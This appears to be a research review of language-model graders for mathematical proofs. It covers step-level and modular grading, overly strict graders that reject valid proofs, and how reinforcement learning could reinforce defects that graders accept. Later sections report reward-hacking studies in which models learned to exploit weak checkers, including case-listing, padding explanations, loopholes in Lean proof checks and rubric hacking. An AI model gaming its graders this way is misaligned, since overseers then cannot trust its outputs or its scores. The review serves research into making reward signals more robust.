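A grader that misses a defect on every reading may still be able to detect it, since it gets the same instructions each time and may repeat the oversight. Ospanov and colleagues found that repeated grading left Gemini 3 Pro's kappa on their altered olympiad solutions at 0.45, but having the model defend every possible score and rate the defences raised kappa to 0.63. The same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's kappa from 0.30 to 0.57 but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 0.64 to 0.66. At least for Gemini and Qwen, some of the disagreement with experts seems to have come from how they reached a score rather than from a lack of mathematical ability.

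### Checking a proof in smaller pieces

Instructions can also direct the grader to one part of the proof at a time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* tested a method in which the grader reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. The paper's scores on IMO-GradingBench imply that this reduced the share of flawed proofs GPT-5-mini accepted from about 34% to 18%. The share of valid proofs it rejected rose from 8% to 15%.

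*Theoria* found that step-by-step grading helped mainly with hidden premises. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a demanding version of this on 21 machine-written proofs from the First Proof project, 11 valid and 10 flawed. For each step, the grader had to write out the missing detail and list what the step took from the proof, what it took from outside and what was routine. It could approve a step only if it had a proof or a precise source for each outside result. If it couldn't approve every step after repeated attempts, it rejected the proof.

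Sun compared this method with simpler ones that used the same model, GPT-5.4. The results are averages over three trials. A rejection counted as correct only if the grader pointed to a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, ordinary prompt | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Whole proof, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9.0 | 9.0 |
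| Every step written out in detail | 8.0 | 10.0 |

Telling the grader to be strict barely helped it catch flawed proofs and made it reject one more valid proof. Having it read sentence by sentence worked better on both flawed and valid proofs. Having it write out every step caught one more flawed proof than reading sentence by sentence but rejected one more valid one, so those two methods tied at 18 correct out of 21. The test had only ten flawed proofs, so even catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 28%.

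The flawed proof that only the detailed method caught depends on an invented theorem, a false general rule in topology. Requiring a source for every outside result is well suited to exposing this kind of error, but the grader's success was partly accidental. In ten further runs on a shortened version, it rejected the proof nine times, and Sun found that it objected because the claim contradicted earlier statements. That objection doesn't identify the error, because the claim was part of a proof by contradiction, where contradictions are expected.

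Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when asked to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps" rather than to say whether the proof was correct. The new wording may not explain this result, because the problems and expert comments were already online, and Sun suspects that Gemini was trained on some of this material.

Barkallah and colleagues have a language model rewrite the proof before grading, dividing it into modules that each have their own premises, conclusion and proof. The grader checks each module separately, assuming that any earlier result it uses is correct. A final model call then decides which objections are serious enough to matter.

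One example is a solution to a 2024 IMO problem. An early result shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma treats this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since {1, −2} satisfies the early result but has members of both signs. The rewritten proof states the early result as a premise right beside the lemma that misuses it, and the grader caught the error.

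The format is well suited to exposing hidden premises, since every module has to list its assumptions. It should also help catch circular reasoning, because the rules don't allow a chain of modules to lead back to itself. The study doesn't report separate results for either defect.

Barkallah and colleagues compared their modular method with whole-proof grading on research-level proofs from First Proof, using GPT-5.5 for both. Referees had identified 24 errors in the proofs, and a grader had to describe an error correctly to get credit for it. With one run, the modular method found 66% of the errors and whole-proof grading found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Just over three quarters of each method's objections were correct. Repeating the modular check raised the share of errors it found to 71%, but repeating the whole-proof check hardly helped. The same pattern appeared in AdvancedMathBench,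 with a weaker model and different proofs.

The improvement seems to come partly from stating the premises explicitly, not just from splitting the proof. On olympiad solutions, a model also judged each original step separately, with the rest of the solution available. It needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as one whole-proof call, although it raised fewer false objections. Rewriting the proof and then grading it in a single call did better than ordinary grading.

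A model that fills gaps in a proof while grading could also fill them while rewriting. The model is instructed not to repair the argument or add justifications, and a separate check compares each rewritten module with the original. Removing that check made the results only slightly worse, so such repairs may be fairly rare.

Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 research papers whose authors had later acknowledged particular mistakes. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini had still missed about 40% of those mistakes, whichever method the researchers used. The model may be unable to recognise them, or it may need a different kind of instruction.

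### Valid proofs that strict graders reject

GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench, and 94 of these 95 rejections were due to excessive strictness. In an example from Kong and colleagues, a valid proof about stability uses the standard technique of replacing a complicated system with a simpler linear approximation. A grader rejected the proof because it didn't repeat the routine derivation.

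The grading prompt may have encouraged this, since it tells the grader to "note the gap explicitly and judge conservatively" when a step is plausible but under-justified. But Claude Opus 4.8 had the same instructions and accepted nearly all the valid proofs, so models seem to apply "conservatively" very differently.

Sun's detailed method rejected three valid proofs over similar omissions. Two divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's stated condition allows those entries to be zero, but specialists usually take them to be positive in this setting. The third assumes that a group is linear (roughly, that matrices can represent it), which experts in the field take for granted. The grader was right that each proof relies on an unstated premise, but experts accepted them because the proofs' readers would supply it.

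Some apparent false rejections are due to mistakes in the labels. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* reports a review of 20 proofs from IMO-GradingBench that GPT-5 had rejected and experts had passed. The reviewers judged that nine contained critical errors the experts had missed, nine had minor errors and only two of the objections were baseless. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, they judged 18 of the 20 objections baseless. The reviewers were assessing their own method, but the contrast between the models is large enough to suggest that benchmarks overstate how often strict grading leads strong graders to reject valid proofs.

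### Why unproved steps are hardest

Checking more closely for false statements should lead graders to reject few valid proofs, because a counterexample shows that a statement is false, and a valid proof has no false lemmas. The same is true of omitted cases if the grader can produce an object that the argument fails to cover. But an unproved step that happens to be true has no counterexample. The grader can only point to a missing argument, and valid prose proofs also leave arguments out, so closer checking may lead graders to reject more of them.

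With the False Lemma Verifier, one of the prompts that Naik and colleagues found, the grader rejects a proof only after finding a counterexample. It failed very few valid proofs but missed many flawed ones. With Extreme Skeptic, the grader objects to anything without a justification, "however obvious it seems". It missed few flawed proofs but failed many valid ones. Extra care cannot remove this trade-off, because the grader also needs a standard for what the writer may leave out.

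Applying such a standard means judging how hard the gap would be to fill. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) points out that a grader that can't solve the problem may find a gap but can't judge whether it is serious or fixable. Ma and colleagues saw this problem in their own grader, which often gave partial credit to proofs that relied on a false general claim. It treated the claim as merely lacking justification, even though the error invalidated the whole method.

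Kong and colleagues' guidelines count a small omitted justification as a recoverable error, which makes a proof invalid for scoring. But their analysis treats a grader as too strict if it rejects a proof over a conventional omission. An expert's label for a proof with a one-line gap could therefore depend on what that expert considers conventional. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly accepts some proofs with omitted steps and wrongly rejects others.

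More specific instructions about what a proof may assume could help with both kinds of mistake. When Sun told the detailed grader that the group was linear and gave it a sketch of a correct solution, it accepted the valid proof it had rejected before. It still checked the difficult steps, raising two objections and then withdrawing both.

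## Which accepted defects training would reinforce

When a grader accepts a flawed proof on a benchmark, one score is too high. In training, the error also affects what the model writes afterwards. A common training method has the model write several proofs of the same problem, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. The model then becomes more likely to write proofs like those that scored above average and less likely to write proofs like those that scored below it.

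A defect can therefore spread only if the model produces it and the grader accepts it. Training can't reward a circular argument that the model never writes or an unproved step that the grader always rejects. Experiments with planted defects measure how often graders accept a defect, and reading model proofs shows how often the model produces one, but predicting the effect of training requires both.

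### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates into a quantity they call exposure, the number of rewards a pattern can expect to earn in one training step:

exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × share of those that the grader accepts.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A language-model grader's verdict was the only reward, and the model wrote 256 responses at each of 300 steps. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 patterns and how often the grader accepted each one. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

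The model exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2.

These patterns were degenerate answers containing no real mathematics, rather than defects in proofs. The researchers seeded them into the model's training data because it almost never produced them on its own. In the main runs, the seeded answers replaced about a quarter of the examples in a preliminary round of training. Without seeding, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, in under 4% of the examples, and exposure again identified which would spread first every time. The experiment is good evidence about which of several available patterns spreads first, but little evidence about how often any of them would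 spread in ordinary training.

Exposure also doesn't predict what happens later in training. Once a pattern appears in most of the responses, the group's average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own rate, so only responses that the grader accepts more often can still become more common. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern, which the grader accepted more often, had replaced the early leader by step 300.

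### Two hypothetical defects

Suppose that defect A appears in 20% of a model's proofs and the grader accepts 10% of those. Defect B appears in only 2%, but the grader accepts 60% of those. (These numbers are invented.) In 256 attempts,

- A earns 256 × 0.20 × 0.10, or about 5.1 rewards
- B earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.60, or about 3.1 rewards.

By exposure, A is the likelier to spread first, although its miss rate is only a sixth of B's.

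That ranking assumes that almost all the other proofs fail. A pattern becomes more common only if the grader accepts it more often than the average response. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a certain pattern would spread first in one of their runs, but the grader accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the average response, so it did not spread. A pattern with lower exposure spread instead.

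The same correction applies to A and B. About 51 of the 256 proofs have defect A. If 30% of all proofs pass, 51 average proofs would receive about 15 rewards. The proofs with defect A receive 5.1, which is about 10 fewer. The table shows this difference for three pass rates.

| Share of all proofs that pass | A's rewards, compared with average proofs | B's rewards, compared with average proofs |
|---|---|---|
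| 4% | +3.1 | +2.9 |
| 8% | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| 30% | −10.2 | +1.5 |

Training would reinforce defect A more than defect B only if fewer than about 4.4% of all proofs pass. If no proof has both defects, passing proofs with A or B already make up 3.2% of all proofs, so nearly every other proof would have to fail. If 30% of all proofs pass, training would discourage A and still encourage B.

A pass rate that low is more plausible than it sounds, because the method compares attempts at the same problem. A model that does well overall may still fail every attempt at some problems, and there an accepted flawed proof is compared only with other flawed attempts. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the model. In seven pairs the model exploited a pattern on the hard problems only, and it never did so on the easy ones. An accepted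 exploit also carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems, where fewer other responses passed.

On hard problems, models also tend to assert a step when they can't find its proof. Of the seven recurring defects, unproved steps seem the most likely to become more common, because models write them often and even strong graders accept a good share of them. Circular arguments seem less likely to increase because they are rarer, and the graders in *Theoria* caught all nine planted examples. These are inferences from separate studies, since nobody seems to have measured how often a model writes each defect and how often a grader accepts it, and then trained that model.

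The grader also has to accept the defect fairly consistently. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, because they don't reward any particular habit more than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. After training, 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% without the fault. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

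When a model is trained to write proofs, a grader's persistent mistakes matter more than its occasional ones. The trained grader for AdvancedMathBench repeated many of its mistakes each time it read the same proof. But a model could learn to leave steps unproved only if the grader regularly accepted such gaps across many problems, and rereading the same proofs doesn't test that.

### What models learned from weak checkers

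The closest experiments outside mathematics show models learning to leave out work that the checker doesn't require. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles about trains. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The task is to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so "train 0 goes east" also passes.

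To detect such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer again. A general rule still works after this, but a list of named trains doesn't. They then trained two copies of the same model, one with the weak checker and one with the renaming checker. In the first copy, a gap between the two checkers' scores opened partway through training and kept widening, while in the second it stayed near zero. Since only the checker differed, this is good evidence that the reward caused the model to list trains, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

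Among models already in use, GPT-5 and others trained with automatically checked rewards also listed cases sometimes, while the models without such training never did. Of the 498 lists, 458 were answers to the harder half of the puzzles. Some lists looked like general rules but named particular cars.

The equivalent in a proof would fall somewhere between generalising from examples and changing the problem, since the answer settles the given cases but omits the general claim. A grader that reads the argument is more likely to detect this than a program that checks only labels. Helff and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to mathematics.

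Answers can also grow in ways the checker fails to penalise. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The policy used ten features of the request, and a program could work out exactly which of them determined the decision. The researchers could therefore train the model with a faulty checker while scoring every explanation with an exact one.

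One faulty checker tested only whether the features in the explanation were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features could never lower its score, and the model learned to add them. In one run, the average number of features the model cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In another, the faulty checker's final score was 0.94 out of 1, while the score from an exact checker had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact checker raised the exact score to 0.84 in one run and 0.91 in another.

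Compared with exact training, the faulty checker lowered the final score by 0.22 in the original experiments. It also lowered the score in all ten comparisons that used different software and settings, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, and three of those reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

A marking scheme that adds points for expected ingredients could reward padding in proofs too. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave credit for using Hall's theorem on a graph where the theorem was useless. If a model often earned points that way, training could teach it to mention theorems likely to earn credit, whether or not they helped. An irrelevant but true remark doesn't invalidate a proof, so this habit would add a defect only when the model misapplied the theorem or relied on it in place of an argument.

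Models can also learn to exploit the checks on formal proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the pass rate in a training run on Lean proofs surged around the 80th step because the model had found loopholes in the checks. Those loopholes were faults in the checking software, so they don't show which mathematical defects a prose grader would reinforce.

### Whether the mix of defects changes

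There appears to be no published record of how the mix of defects changes during a training run on prose proofs. Gupta and Joshi's table of training outcomes includes no such run. Two studies of other tasks classified the defects, and their results suggest different answers about which ones training would reinforce.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A grader checked each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger models later reviewed its decisions. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three reviewers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

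GPT-5.4 helped to classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer never stated, much as proof graders supply missing arguments. The other 29% were loose matches, such as accepting a related idea in place of the required one. These shares stayed nearly the same throughout training and were similar for a much stronger grader, which made about a seventh as many mistakes.

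So the number of accepted flaws can grow without one kind becoming dominant. The degenerate answers in the exposure experiment could replace the whole response to any problem, whereas these answers had to meet different criteria for each question. Proofs are probably more like these answers, since a gap that passes in one proof can't simply be copied into another.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found that changing the reward can change the mix of flaws. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model once with a reward for a correct final answer and once with a grader that scored the whole solution against a marking scheme. They then classified solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning.

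| Flaw | Trained on final answers | Trained with marking schemes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result appears without a derivation | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Operation used without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 | +76% |

A final-answer check accepts proofs with any of the four flaws whenever the answer is right, so it gives the model no reason to avoid them. The marking schemes penalised the first three directly, and those became less common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to longer solutions, which give the model more opportunities for small mistakes.

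This is the closest evidence about mathematical defects, because the first two rows correspond closely to unproved steps and hidden premises. But it compares two finished models rather than one model at several stages of training, and the problems required answers, not proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes and classified the flaws, so a defect it tends to overlook could have gone unpenalized by the reward and been left out of the count.

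### A proof-writing model before and after training

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on prose proofs with a language model as the grader. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on proofs by the much larger DeepSeekMath-V2, then rewarded it according to scores from GPT-OSS-20B, which graded each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme.

One of the five grading prompts tested includes a warning that language models "often bluff, hiding their mistakes in subtle areas". The prompt used for training, which produced scores closer to those of human graders, lacks this warning and includes an instruction to give "conservative partial credit" for a plausible step that lacks justification. Training compares scores within a group, so if fifteen attempts at a problem score 0 and one with an unproved step scores 2, training reinforces the one that scored 2, even though the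 grader noticed the gap.

An experienced evaluator on the team read some of the proofs. For five problems, the paper gives the evaluator's marks for both the original model and the trained one:

| Problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Functions on the integers | Guesses the answer without ruling out others (1/7) | Correct (7/7) |
| Increasing functions | Circular argument (1/7) | Miscalculation (1/7) |
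| Polynomials | Generalises from small examples (1/7) | Omits a case (4/7) |
| Equation in whole numbers | Correct (7/7) | Repeats itself and gives no proof (0/7) |
| Geometry | Assumes the triangle is isosceles (0/7) | Miscalculation; works only for a 60° angle (0/7) |

The original model's failures include circular reasoning, generalisation from examples and a hidden premise, while the trained model's are mostly in calculations and cases. The evaluator likewise described the original model's proofs as often obviously flawed and the trained model's as explicit and well structured, with a strong preference for heavy computation in geometry. Five problems are far too few to establish that the mix of defects changed, but they are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for prose proofs.

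Some of the trained model's remaining defects got past a grader. Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers used for evaluation, gave 6 points to the polynomial proof with the omitted case. It also gave full marks to a long geometry proof that the evaluator scored 0. That proof, written with a procedure that lets the model check and revise its work, defined a quantity D and later used the same value for D². It also skipped major calculations by calling them "straightforward (though lengthy)". If graders often miss errors inside long calculations, a model that tends to write such calculations would give them many chances to do so.

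Qu and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model had learned to exploit graders, and they noted that other models tried similar calculations on the geometry problem. But they compared the evaluator's marks with Gemini's, not with those of GPT-OSS-20B, the grader whose mistakes training could have reinforced.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the grader from that of fine-tuning on DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, which came first. The model may have stopped writing circular arguments during fine-tuning, before the grader rewarded any proofs. On one benchmark, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 20.4% to 39.5%, and the training with rewards that followed raised it only to 40.0%. On another, fine-tuning raised the score from 19.5% to 33.3%, and training with rewards raised it to 44.9%.
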